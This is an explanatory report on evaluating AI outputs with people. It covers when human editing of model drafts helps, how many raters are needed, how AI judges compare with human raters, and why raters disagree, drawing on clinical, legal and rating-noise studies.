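Three later studies compared a person alone, a model alone and a person working from the model's output. In Kyoto, Takayama and colleagues had 17 physicians prepare documents for six simulated eye patients. Song and colleagues had three independent physicians rate the Seoul notes blind. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had 66 law students check debt cases in which a creditor asked to win because the defendant had not responded. For each legal requirement, half the students saw a recommendation from a system based on GPT-4.1, with quotations from the court filings. They accepted or rejected findings and did not rewrite anything.

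| Study and measure | Person alone | Model alone | Person with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takayama and colleagues: discharge summaries, 0 to 10 | 6.9 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| Takayama and colleagues: referral letters, 0 to 10 | 6.8 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Song and colleagues: correctness, 1 to 5 | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Song and colleagues: conciseness, 1 to 5 | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Worledge and colleagues: average accuracy on seven requirements | 88% | 93% | 94% |

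Correction clearly helped in Kyoto, but in Seoul the raters judged the unedited drafts slightly more correct than the edited ones. That difference may not be real, because the raters saw each draft six times, once alongside each physician's notes, and may have come to recognise it. When Song and colleagues counted only the first rating of each case, the edited notes were still more concise than the drafts but did not differ significantly in other ways.

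The quality of the drafts probably explains much of the contrast. The Kyoto drafts came from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small general model that filled in templates and left plenty to fix, while the Seoul team had trained its model on discharge notes from its own hospital. The physicians in Seoul also spent a median of only 32 seconds on each edited note, compared with roughly six minutes for a discharge summary in Kyoto. Only one evaluator rated each case in Kyoto, so that result is less certain than its size suggests.

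The law students did about five percentage points better with the system than without it, and worked 26% faster. But their lead over the system alone was only about one point, which was not statistically significant. They caught most of its mistakes, probably helped by the quotations, but also accepted some that unaided students had avoided.

Editing a strong draft can make it worse. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested g-AMIE, a system built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash that interviews patients and drafts a diagnosis, a plan and a message. Experienced physicians edited its notes on 60 simulated patients without knowing whether a person or the system had written each note. Independent physicians judged that the edits improved diagnostic quality in about 4 cases and reduced it in 13. When the same group edited notes by less experienced physicians,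 their edits improved 20% of those notes. The editors worked only from a transcript, while a physician who has met the patient may have information that the model lacks.

*Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?* (2026) reports that language models can match human post-editors when correcting machine translations. A company should therefore compare human corrections with a model's corrections as well as with the unedited draft.

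Human correction still helps most when drafts are weak or the editor has information the model lacks. *For the record* cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The models in the recent trials were far weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so editors probably have less room to improve drafts now, and the remaining errors may be harder to see.

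Editors may do better if they learn how their edits turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the studies in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Combinations of people and AI did somewhat better when participants received feedback on outcomes. AI explanations were associated with better results when people also got feedback and with worse results when they didn't. These comparisons are between different studies, so other differences among the studies could explain the results. Still, a company already has the blind readers' verdicts and can easily share them with its editors.

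### When to stop correcting

A company should decide whether to have people correct outputs separately for each class of output, such as discharge letters for patients who saw no specialist. In the Seoul study, the edited notes were the most clinically useful for patients whom emergency physicians had treated alone, but the unedited drafts were more useful when specialists had been involved. An average over all patients would have hidden this difference.

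To test a class, the company draws a random sample of its drafts, has editors correct them as usual, and gives both versions to readers who don't know which is which. Experts with more time also check both versions against the source material and count the serious errors. The company can stop correcting the class if the unedited drafts have few enough serious errors to be usable and correction improves them too little to justify its cost. It should set both limits before looking at the results.

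Good average quality is not enough to meet the first condition. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, from a Dutch hospital, reviewers rated 97.6% of the model's letters as equivalent to the physicians' in correctness. But both reviewers trusted 85.3% of the model's letters, compared with 95.5% of the physicians'. Both rejected nine of the model's 292 letters and none of the physicians'.

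Measuring rare errors also requires large samples. If experts find no serious errors in n drafts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Finding none in 300 drafts therefore shows only that the rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below one in a thousand requires about 3,000 drafts with no serious errors.

For the second condition, suppose that 1,000 drafts contain 20 serious errors, and that the editors remove 12 but introduce 5 new ones. That leaves 13, a net reduction of 7. At five minutes a draft, the editing takes 83 hours, or almost 12 hours for each serious error prevented, which may be a good use of time for letters about medicines. If the blind readers also preferred the corrected version in only 110 of 200 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the preference rate would run from 48% to 62%, so the edits might not have improved the rest of the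 text.

If the drafts are too dangerous to use unedited and the editors catch few of the errors, dropping the editors would save money but make no one safer. The company should instead give the editors more time, show them the evidence for each statement, or have people write these texts. Where it does stop routine editing, it should keep correcting a small random sample and repeat the full test whenever the model, its instructions or the kind of case changes.

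## How many raters, and which outputs need them

One rater's score for a reply is partly luck. She may be tired, skim a sentence, or hesitate between a 3 and a 4. If raters make such errors independently, averaging their scores cancels much of the error. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average:

R_k = kr / (1 + (k - 1)r)

k is the number of raters, r is the reliability of one rater's scores, as measured by the ICC, and R_k is the reliability of the k raters' average score. The formula follows because averaging k ratings divides the variance from random error by k without changing the variance from real differences between outputs.

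Reaching a reliability of 0.8 takes 12 raters if r is 0.25 and 4 if r is 0.5. If random error is the only concern, a company could therefore pay the better rater up to three times as much per rating. The ratio is the same for any target reliability, because the number of raters needed is proportional to (1 - r)/r, which is 3 for the weaker rater and 1 for the better one.

Even raters who barely agree can produce a stable average if there are enough of them. *TasteBench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict how foods taste, reports a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.077 among untrained tasters. But the panel's average ranking of the products had a split-half reliability of 0.825, which means that two halves of the panel produced similar rankings. With an r as low as 0.077, an average would need about 48 raters to reach a reliability of 0.8.

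### What averaging leaves in

Spearman-Brown counts everything raters have in common as a real difference between outputs. If lay raters all give polished replies half a point too much, they agree more, and the formula reports higher reliability. A second calculation keeps the two kinds of error apart. Suppose each rating is off by a shared bias b plus a random error with variance s². The expected squared error of an average of k ratings is then

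b² + s²/k

If the standard deviation of random error, s, is 1 for every rater, the average of four experts who share a bias of 0.1 has an expected squared error of 0.01 + 0.25, or 0.26. The average of a hundred lay raters who share a bias of 0.5 has the same expected squared error, 0.25 + 0.01. Each expert is worth 25 lay raters here, although their random errors are equally large. A fifth expert lowers the expected squared error to 0.21, which no number of lay raters can match because their bias alone contributes 0.25.

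A bias that affects all outputs equally does less damage than one that favours some over others. If raters overrate every reply by half a point, the better of two replies still gets the higher score, although a company that releases replies scoring above 4 will release too many. But raters who add half a point only for fluent writing may rank a fluent wrong reply above a clumsy correct one.

Nobody can learn b from the ratings alone, so the company needs a better standard for at least a sample of outputs. It can plant errors, wait for later events to show which advice was wrong, or have experts check a random sample against the source material without a time limit. The average difference between the lay and expert scores on that random sample estimates how much more biased the lay raters are than the experts.

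Such a check takes a fair number of outputs. With one lay and one expert rating for each of 100 outputs, and s equal to 1 for both groups, the estimated difference has a margin of error of about 0.28. With 400 outputs, the margin is 0.14. In the example above, the company would find a difference of about 0.4 rather than the full 0.5, because the experts have a bias of 0.1. The check can't detect any bias that both groups share. The company should also compare the groups separately on different kinds of replies, such as long and short or fluent and clumsy ones, because large differences in opposite directions can cancel out in the average.

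Which scores count as biased depends on what the ratings are meant to measure. If the company wants to know whether general readers enjoy a story, the writing graduates' scores may be the biased ones.

### More raters or more outputs

With money for 1,000 ratings, a company can have raters score 1,000 replies once or 100 replies ten times. Scoring more replies gives a better estimate of the model's average quality. The variance of the estimate is (V + s²/K)/N, where N is the number of replies, K the number of ratings for each, V the variance in true quality between replies, and s² the variance of the raters' error. If V and s² are both 1, the standard error is 0.045 with 1,000 replies and 0.105 with 100. Extra ratings per reply reduce only the error from raters, while extra replies also reduce the error from which replies were sampled.

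*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports the same pattern when people rank competing systems. Rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

The company needs more raters when it wants to know how opinion divides. If 30% of users would find a reply offensive, about 17% of five-rater groups will contain nobody who objects. Even with 40 raters, the company can estimate the share of users who object only to within about 14 percentage points.

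Pandita, Korn and colleagues at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied this trade-off in *Forest vs Tree* (2025). They fitted a simulation to five existing sets of ratings, on subjects such as toxic comments and chatbot safety, and used it to generate answers for artificial raters and two artificial models. Model A drew its answers from the same distribution as the raters, while model B's distribution included some random noise. They then looked for the fewest ratings a statistical test needed to tell the two models apart.

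They compared the models in several ways. Accuracy is the share of items on which a model's most common answer matches the raters' most common answer. Total variation measures how far the model's mix of answers differs from the raters' mix. If 60% of raters call a comment offensive and the model calls it offensive 90% of the time, accuracy counts this as a match, but total variation records a difference of 0.3 for each of the two answers, or 0.6 in all. These are the smallest budgets that worked for three of the datasets when model B's distribution was 30% noise:

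| Dataset | Accuracy: total ratings | Ratings per item | Total variation: total ratings | Ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |

*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), Google's own account of the work, reports that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few to measure the range of opinion, and that reliable results often take more than ten. For matching the majority, it also recommends adding items first. One dataset of tweets about jobs was an exception. There, 100 ratings per item worked best even for matching the majority, perhaps because raters chose among 12 categories.

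The large numbers in the last column call for caution because a budget of 1,000 ratings at 140 per item covers only seven comments. Seven were enough in the simulation because every comment came from one simple distribution, but seven replies could not represent everything that people ask a medical assistant. The best number of ratings per comment also depends on the purpose. For the offensiveness data, 140 gave the strongest evidence that the two models differed, but 7 gave the narrowest confidence interval. Pandita and colleagues did not test their recommendations on newly collected ratings, which would have cost more than their laboratory could afford.

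The number of responses needed per item also depends on the statistical method. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item could make results more reproducible on a fixed budget. But in one comparison in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), a different way of resampling the data cut the number from 100 to 40.

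A company that wants to compare two versions of its assistant should collect one rating for each of many replies, and have a second person rate perhaps a tenth of them to measure agreement. If it has to decide whether a single letter is safe to send, rating other outputs won't help, but it can use the Spearman-Brown formula to work out how many people should read that letter.

### Choosing which outputs people see

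A popular assistant writes far more replies than people can read. The expected benefit of having a person check one of them is

chance of an error × chance that the rater catches it × harm the error would do

Suppose a reply about medicines has a 1% chance of stating a dangerous dose, the harm would cost $50,000, and a pharmacist would catch the error 80% of the time. The pharmacist's check is worth $400. Another reply has a 30% chance of sounding curt, which might cost $2 in goodwill, so a check by an equally observant rater is worth 48 cents. If each check costs $5, the company should have a person check the medical reply but not the other, even though the other is much more likely to be faulty. The estimates of harm will be rough, but they only need to be accurate enough to distinguish a harm of a few dollars from one of thousands.

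An AI judge, a model that scores or compares outputs in place of a rater, can help estimate the chance of an error. When a reward model compares two replies, the Bradley-Terry formula converts the gap between their scores into the probability that the higher-scoring reply is preferred. A gap of 0.2 gives 55% and a gap of 3 gives 95%, so a person is more useful on the pair with the smaller gap. Before relying on these probabilities, the company should check that raters agree with about 95% of the verdicts given a 95% probability. It can also run several AI judges, or run the same judge again with the replies in reverse order, and send the case to a person if the verdicts differ.

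None of these signals exposes an error that every judge makes confidently, so people also need to read a random sample of the rest. Suppose a company has 10,000 replies a week and can pay for 600 ratings. It might have two pharmacists read each of the 150 replies that mention a dose, and one rater read each of the 200 most uncertain replies. The last 100 ratings could go to replies drawn at random from the remaining 9,650. Even if those 100 contain no serious errors, the rate of serious errors among the 9,650 could still be about 3%, or roughly 290 replies a week. The company can't estimate that rate from the uncertain replies, because it picked them for being difficult.

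In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had humans label selected pairs of replies in the training data. GPT-4o first chose the better reply in every pair, and the researchers trained a reward model on those choices. They then sorted the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores supported GPT-4o's choice. They kept choices with strong support, automatically reversed those that the scores strongly contradicted, and sent pairs with weaker contradictions to human raters. They then retrained the reward model, counting each human label four times, and repeated the process over several rounds.

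On Anthropic's 2022 data, the reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels alone to 89.6% with human labels for a targeted 6% of the pairs. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7%. The gain per human label was 15.9 times as large with targeted pairs as with randomly chosen ones on the Anthropic data, and 5.3 times as large on the summaries. Accuracy hardly changed when the same rounds were run without human labels.

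These figures probably overstate the savings. Xu and colleagues reused the labels already in the datasets instead of hiring raters, and they first changed many of them. They trained a reward model on all the human labels, reversed the 25% of Anthropic's labels and 20% of the summary labels that contradicted its scores, and treated the result as correct. They defend this by showing that a language model trained on the changed labels did better than one trained on the originals, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged that test. The method's "human" labels therefore all agreed with a reward model's scores, which made them easier to predict than real raters' labels would be. Some of the reversed labels may also have recorded honest minority preferences.

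People can also correct an AI judge's overall estimate without reading everything it judged. Suppose the judge marks 12% of 2,000 replies as harmful. In a random sample of 250, raters mark 15% as harmful and the judge marks 11%. The judge is 4 points too low on the sample, so adding 4 points to its overall figure gives a corrected estimate of 16%.

Such estimates can account for the judge's confidence. If it gives a reply a 55% chance of being harmful, the reply can count as 0.55 instead of a full yes. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) argues for using these probabilities. Its simulations combine an AI's answers for 2,000 items with 250 to 1,250 human judgements, with either one or five judgements for each item that people rated.

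### AI judges as substitutes

Some AI judges already match individual raters. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people scored 168 images using a reference explanation. Their weighted kappa with one another averaged 0.531, and the AI judge's kappa with each of them ranged from 0.532 to 0.581. A fifth person would not have made the scores more reliable. The reference explanation probably helped by showing everyone what to look for. But Gemini 2.5 Pro also agreed with the experts on empathy about as well as they agreed with one another, so a reference is not always necessary.

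AI judges do much worse at judging research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals from 45 prompts. Four researchers from a group of ten scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

At first, researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues in the other pair only 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. After discussion, the figure was 68% for preferences that researchers reported with strong confidence, but 49% overall. Discussion therefore seems to have helped only where it left someone confident, and even that result is uncertain because there were only 65 strong-confidence preferences. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs that a confident researcher had scored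 at least two points apart.

On these 92 pairs, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. The human estimate uses one score per proposal, picked at random from those of the two researchers who had not discussed it with the person whose preference was the standard. For 50 of the pairs, the same other researcher had scored both proposals, and agreement was 83%.

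Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same prompt, hiding the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points. More computation helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting.

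Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this task, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Each model's score is based on only 92 pairs and has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points, so small differences between models could be noise.

The researchers' preferences are an imperfect standard too. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. Their preferences also don't show which proposals would have led to useful research. Still, a company that replaced these researchers with a model would lose most of what they agree on.

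In counselling, the main problem was a bias that the AI judges shared. Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, had 15 counselling experts and four AI judges score 18 simulated sessions in Japanese. On a scale from 1 to 5, the judges' average scores for overall quality were 1.17 to 1.93 points higher than the experts'. Each judge scored every session three times. Some gave nearly the same scores each time, but those judges were not necessarily closer to the experts.

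Expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance of the random error, and repeating a judge's ratings can reduce only the variance. If the experts' average is right, a judge with a bias of 1.17 and no random error has an expected squared error of 1.37, while one expert with a bias of 0.1 and a random error variance of 1 has an expected squared error of 1.01. The bias depended on what was being rated, however. Claude Opus 4.8 scored overall quality 1.17 points too high, but its average score for how well the counsellor worked in partnership with the client was only 0.02 points from the experts'.

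Matching people's average scores is not enough either. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), which compares AI and human reviews of research proposals, suggests that AI judges may match those averages without reliably separating strong proposals from weak ones.

### Why AI judges can agree with one another but not with people

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agreement among AI judges is a sign of accuracy, using answers to everyday questions about health, money and daily life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five AI judges scored each answer. The table gives the average correlation between the scores of two people, of two AI judges, and of a person and an AI judge.

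| What they scored | Two people | Two AI judges | Judge and person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
| Invented content | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |
| Meeting the task's checkable requirements | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |

On language, the judges agreed with one another as much as people did, but they agreed with people only 58% as much. The judges evidently shared some standard that the people did not. Mukherjee and colleagues suspect that similar training data and methods are the cause, although their study can't establish this.

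A simple model gives a rough estimate of how much of the judges' agreement reflects the standard people share. It assumes that people's scores reflect one common standard plus independent noise, and that the judges' scores reflect that standard, another that only judges share, and noise. The correlations then imply that people's standard accounts for about a third of what the judges have in common on language (0.207² / (0.357 × 0.356) = 0.34) and about 70% on the checkable requirements.

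The Spearman-Brown formula would give the average of the five judges a reliability of 0.73 on language, because it counts differences between answers on both standards as real. Adding judges would push the figure towards 1 without making the other standard any more relevant.

Averaging several AI judges' ratings brought them somewhat closer to human ratings. For language, Mukherjee and colleagues found that individual judges had a correlation of about 0.25 with the average of two human raters. With five judges, the correlation rose to about 0.38, and the researchers estimate that an unlimited number of similar judges would reach about 0.40. A third human rater reached 0.43. So a large panel of AI judges came close to one human rater but could not replace a group of them. For the checkable requirements, two judges together did slightly better than the third human rater.

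These results come from only five judges, including the older GPT-4, and the gap between AI and human agreement almost vanished in Telugu, so a company has to test its own judges on its own outputs. It should set one rater aside and compare both her and the AI judge with the same remaining raters. A less careful comparison can make the judge look better than it is. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared judges with the average of all three people on the checkable requirements, the correlation rose from 0.418 to 0.519. That is higher than the 0.474 between two people, but only because an average of three people is less noisy than one person and so easier to match.

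## Finding out why raters disagree

Suppose two pharmacists read the same reply about a blood thinner, and one gives it 2 out of 5 while the other gives it 4. More raters would make the average steadier but wouldn't explain the gap. One pharmacist may have skimmed the reply. The instructions may not say how much a missing warning matters. If the user didn't mention her age, each pharmacist may have pictured a different patient. One may score every reply low, or may think a chatbot should never discuss doses. Or the reply may be so borderline that either score is reasonable.

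Each cause needs a different remedy. A company that retrains the pharmacist who objects to chatbots discussing doses will suppress an objection it should consider. Kraus and Kroll advise fixing disagreement caused by inattention or unclear guidelines and keeping disagreement that comes from raters' beliefs and experience. In practice these causes often overlap. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, notes that ambiguous language can divide raters by background.

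### Level, pattern and occasion noise

*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) distinguishes several kinds of unwanted variation among people who do the same job. Level noise is variation in how severe people are on average, and pattern noise is variation in how they respond to particular cases. Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgements of the same case, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days (an example from *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business). *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) follows the book in treating occasion noise as a passing form of pattern noise. When finding out why raters disagree, it helps to separate occasion noise from lasting pattern noise, because only the lasting kind can reflect a rater's standards.

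Suppose three raters score three replies.

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Leo | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Ruth | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Leo ranks the replies in the same order as Maya but scores each one a point lower, which is level noise. Ruth's average score matches Maya's, but she ranks the replies in the opposite order, and a single round of scores can't show why. If she ranks them the same way again next week, she is probably applying a different standard. If she gives 5, 4 and 3 instead, her first scores were occasion noise.

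A company can measure all three kinds by having every rater score the same outputs and then score some of them again. Kahneman calls the first step a noise audit. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, he tells Nesterak that a noise audit doesn't require knowing the right answer, because it measures only how much people differ. Executives at one insurance company expected their underwriters' judgements to vary by about 10%, but in the audit they varied by about 55%.

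Half the average squared difference between two raters' scores for the same output estimates total noise. Half the average squared difference between one rater's two scores for the same output estimates occasion noise. The variance of the raters' average scores estimates level noise, and the remainder is pattern noise. For example, if the two average squared differences are 1.8 and 0.8, total noise is 0.9 and occasion noise is 0.4. If level noise is 0.2, pattern noise is 0.3. Occasion noise is then 44% of the total, and that share of the disagreement would persist even if every rater had the same standards and severity.

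Occasion noise can be large. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot replies to their own questions, and ten of them judged 75 pairs again three days later. They preferred the same reply in 68% of cases, with 74% agreement where they had first called one reply much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. Dlugos and colleagues describe a survey in which surgeons judged the same 19 cases twice. At least a fifth of the answers changed on 12 of those cases.

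A company should find out how often raters agree with themselves before interpreting how often they agree with one another. Suppose two raters have the same opinion of every pair, but each picks the reply she favours only 80% of the time. Shown the same pair again, each will repeat her own choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and the two will agree with each other equally often. Someone who saw only the 68% agreement between them might look for a difference of opinion that doesn't exist.

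### A test for each cause

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Include pairs of identical replies, and repeat earlier pairs in reverse order | The rater sees differences between identical replies or often contradicts herself |
| Unclear instructions | Ask each rater to explain the criterion in her own words | Raters describe different requirements |
| Missing context | Give the missing facts to half the raters, chosen at random | That half agrees more |
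| General leniency | Compare raters' averages on the same outputs, one criterion at a time | The gap is similar on every criterion |
| Different professional outlook | Repeat items, then interview the raters | The gap recurs on certain criteria or cases, and the rater's reasons fit it |
| Borderline output | Repeat the item, then make the reply slightly better or worse | Individual raters waver, and a small change brings them together |

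The company should test for carelessness first, since a careless rater can produce any of the other patterns. Raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) scored how similar pairs of replies were, and gave identical pairs the maximum score in 31 of 32 judgements. Passing such a check is weak evidence of care, because a rater can notice that two texts match without reading either properly, but failing it is more informative. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of its 972 main judgements because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour.

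*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested how missing context affects agreement between raters. A good answer to "Is coffee good for you?", for example, depends on whether the person asking has high blood pressure. Some raters saw only the question and two replies, while others also saw a list of follow-up questions with the user's answers. Context raised agreement among human raters by about 3 to 5 percentage points. The raters with context also had to check each reply against each of the user's answers before choosing, so some of the gain may come from working through the same checklist.

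For leniency, psychologists have a standard tool, the many-facet Rasch model. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to scores of summaries:

log(P(score c+1) / P(score c)) = quality of the output - severity of the rater - difficulty of the criterion - threshold for that step

If one rater's severity is 0.7 higher than a colleague's, her odds of giving a 4 instead of a 3 are about half of his, since exp(-0.7) is about 0.5. The model gives each rater a single severity, so it fits people who are equally strict on every item. *Rating the Raters* (2026) adds a term for each combination of rater and item. In that study, language models were less severe than expected when deciding whether a comment was hate speech overall. If the extra terms are large, the raters differ in more than leniency, and adding a fixed amount to someone's scores won't make them match the others'.

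### Three psychiatrists and eight qualities

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists score 360 replies from four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. The replies answered invented messages from people with problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and ADHD. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising with the scales and discussing their differences. Each then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

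| Quality | ICC | Rater A's average | Rater B's average | Rater C's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
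| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

These ICCs are very low. The replies may have been much alike, but the raters' averages also differed by up to 1.69 points.

General severity can't explain Rater C's scores. C was far stricter than A on boundaries and empathy, but gave the highest scores on both harm scales. Jafari and colleagues take the high harm scores to mean that C saw more danger. However, a 5 means no foreseeable harm in their printed rubric, which the psychiatrists had in front of them as they scored. All three raters also averaged close to 4 or above, which would be strange if a high score meant grave danger. C therefore probably found the replies less harmful than the other two raters did, but also found them impersonal and unclear about their limits.

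For boundaries, Krippendorff's alpha was -0.203, which is below chance. Alpha can fall this low without the psychiatrists ranking the replies in opposite orders. If one rater gave every reply a 4 and another gave every reply a 2, alpha would be close to -1, although neither would have ranked any reply above another. Similarly, rater C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries, including 163 of the 170 that A scored as 4. Subtracting C's average from C's scores would remove most of the gap, but it would also show that C barely distinguished between the replies.

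The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies to people with hallucinations or suicidal thoughts. For both topics, a psychiatrist's score differed from the mean of the three scores for that reply by an average of 0.60 points, compared with 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. For scale, two scores of 4 and one of 3 give an average difference of 0.44. The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is modest but probably not due to chance (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.26).

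In interviews after the scoring, each psychiatrist described a different outlook. Rater A put safety first, asking of each reply, "could this hurt someone?" A generally passed replies that avoided active harm, which explains why A was the most generous rater overall. Rater B cared most about whether a person would go on to seek help, and failed a safe but cold reply if it made someone close the chat. Rater C stressed cultural context. Because a model has no way to determine how isolated a user is or whom else the user might consult, C gave high marks for boundaries only when a reply said outright that it came from an AI and not a professional. A required only that a reply suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

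Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are defensible clinical philosophies and that averaging them produces a standard nobody holds. The interviews partly support this, because C's stated rule closely matches C's scores. But people can also devise a consistent story afterwards, and with only one psychiatrist per outlook, there is no way to tell a professional philosophy from a personal habit. Nobody scored the same reply twice, so occasion noise may account for some of the disagreement on the other qualities.

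The rubric probably contributed too. For boundaries, a 2 was for replies that had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment, and a 4 was for replies that stated the model's role clearly and recommended professional care when needed. A reply with no disclaimer that recommends a doctor and diagnoses nothing meets half of each description. A could reasonably give it a 4 and C a 2. Which half each rater gave more weight depended on their outlook, but they had to choose because neither description fit the whole reply.

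### 186 physicians on HealthBench

The HealthBench study seems to lead to the opposite conclusion, because the physician's identity made little difference. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, each a reply paired with one criterion. They also estimated the sources of variance in the 186 physicians' yes-or-no labels. Physician identity explained 2.4% of the variance, the criterion explained 15.8%, and neither explained the remaining 81.8%.

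The 2.4% is level noise, meaning that some physicians are stricter overall than others. It corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points in how often a physician marks a criterion as met, so a fairly strict physician might mark 69% of criteria as met and a fairly lenient one 82%. That could matter to a company with one grader, but it explains little of the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

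The 15.8% attributed to the criterion mostly reflects that some criteria are harder to meet than others. The criterion explained only 3.6 to 6.9% of the disagreement itself. Matching physicians to their own specialty had no detectable effect, though the researchers had to infer specialties from the cases each physician graded. The researchers also could not predict disagreement well from the text, so a company may have trouble using software to find the outputs that need a second opinion.

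Missing information mattered more. For 8,526 cases, a separate group of physicians had already classified the uncertainty in the user's message.

| Uncertainty in the message | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only true medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguity multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, from 0.152 to 0.389. When a message leaves out a patient's age or symptoms, each physician has to guess, and they may guess differently. True medical uncertainty left the odds almost unchanged. Physicians who don't know whether a treatment works can still agree that a reply conveys that uncertainty.

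The comparison is observational, and messages with missing context may also differ in other ways, such as attracting vaguer criteria. In the experiment by Malaviya and colleagues, adding context helped by only 3 to 5 points, much less than the 15-point difference here. The uncertainty categories also explained only 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, so most disputes have some other cause.

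Borderline replies account for some of the disagreements. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad replies and divided over those in between. This is partly true by definition, because Borgohain and Mariathas measured a reply's quality by how many physicians passed it, so a reply of middling quality was one that had divided them. When the researchers left out the case in question to reduce this problem, quality explained about 3% of the variation.

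### Why the two studies seem to conflict

With only three psychiatrists, one person with unusual standards can dominate the results, while the same person would barely affect the results from 186 physicians. The tasks also differ. A broad five-point scale such as "boundaries" requires each rater to decide what good boundaries are. With a narrow yes-or-no criterion, the people who wrote it have already settled much of that, so some of the disagreement about outlooks occurred among them rather than among the raters.

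The 2.4% also measures only general leniency, and raters can differ in outlook without differing in their overall averages. Rater C was strict about some qualities and generous about others. A HealthBench physician like that could have an average pass rate and add nothing to the 2.4%. When Borgohain and Mariathas let each physician's leniency vary by criterion, this variation accounted for about half of the variance previously attributed to the criterion. That would be roughly 8% of the total variance, or about three times as much as general leniency.

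Other differences of outlook may be part of the remaining 81.8%. For instance, a physician who is especially cautious with suicidal patients will disagree with her colleagues only on certain cases. The analysis can't separate such lasting reactions from occasion noise, because no physician graded a case twice and 94% of cases had exactly two graders. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise could make up 20 to 40% of the remainder. This estimate is a guess for chatbot replies, because it is based on research in which pathologists who reread biopsies with borderline abnormalities repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

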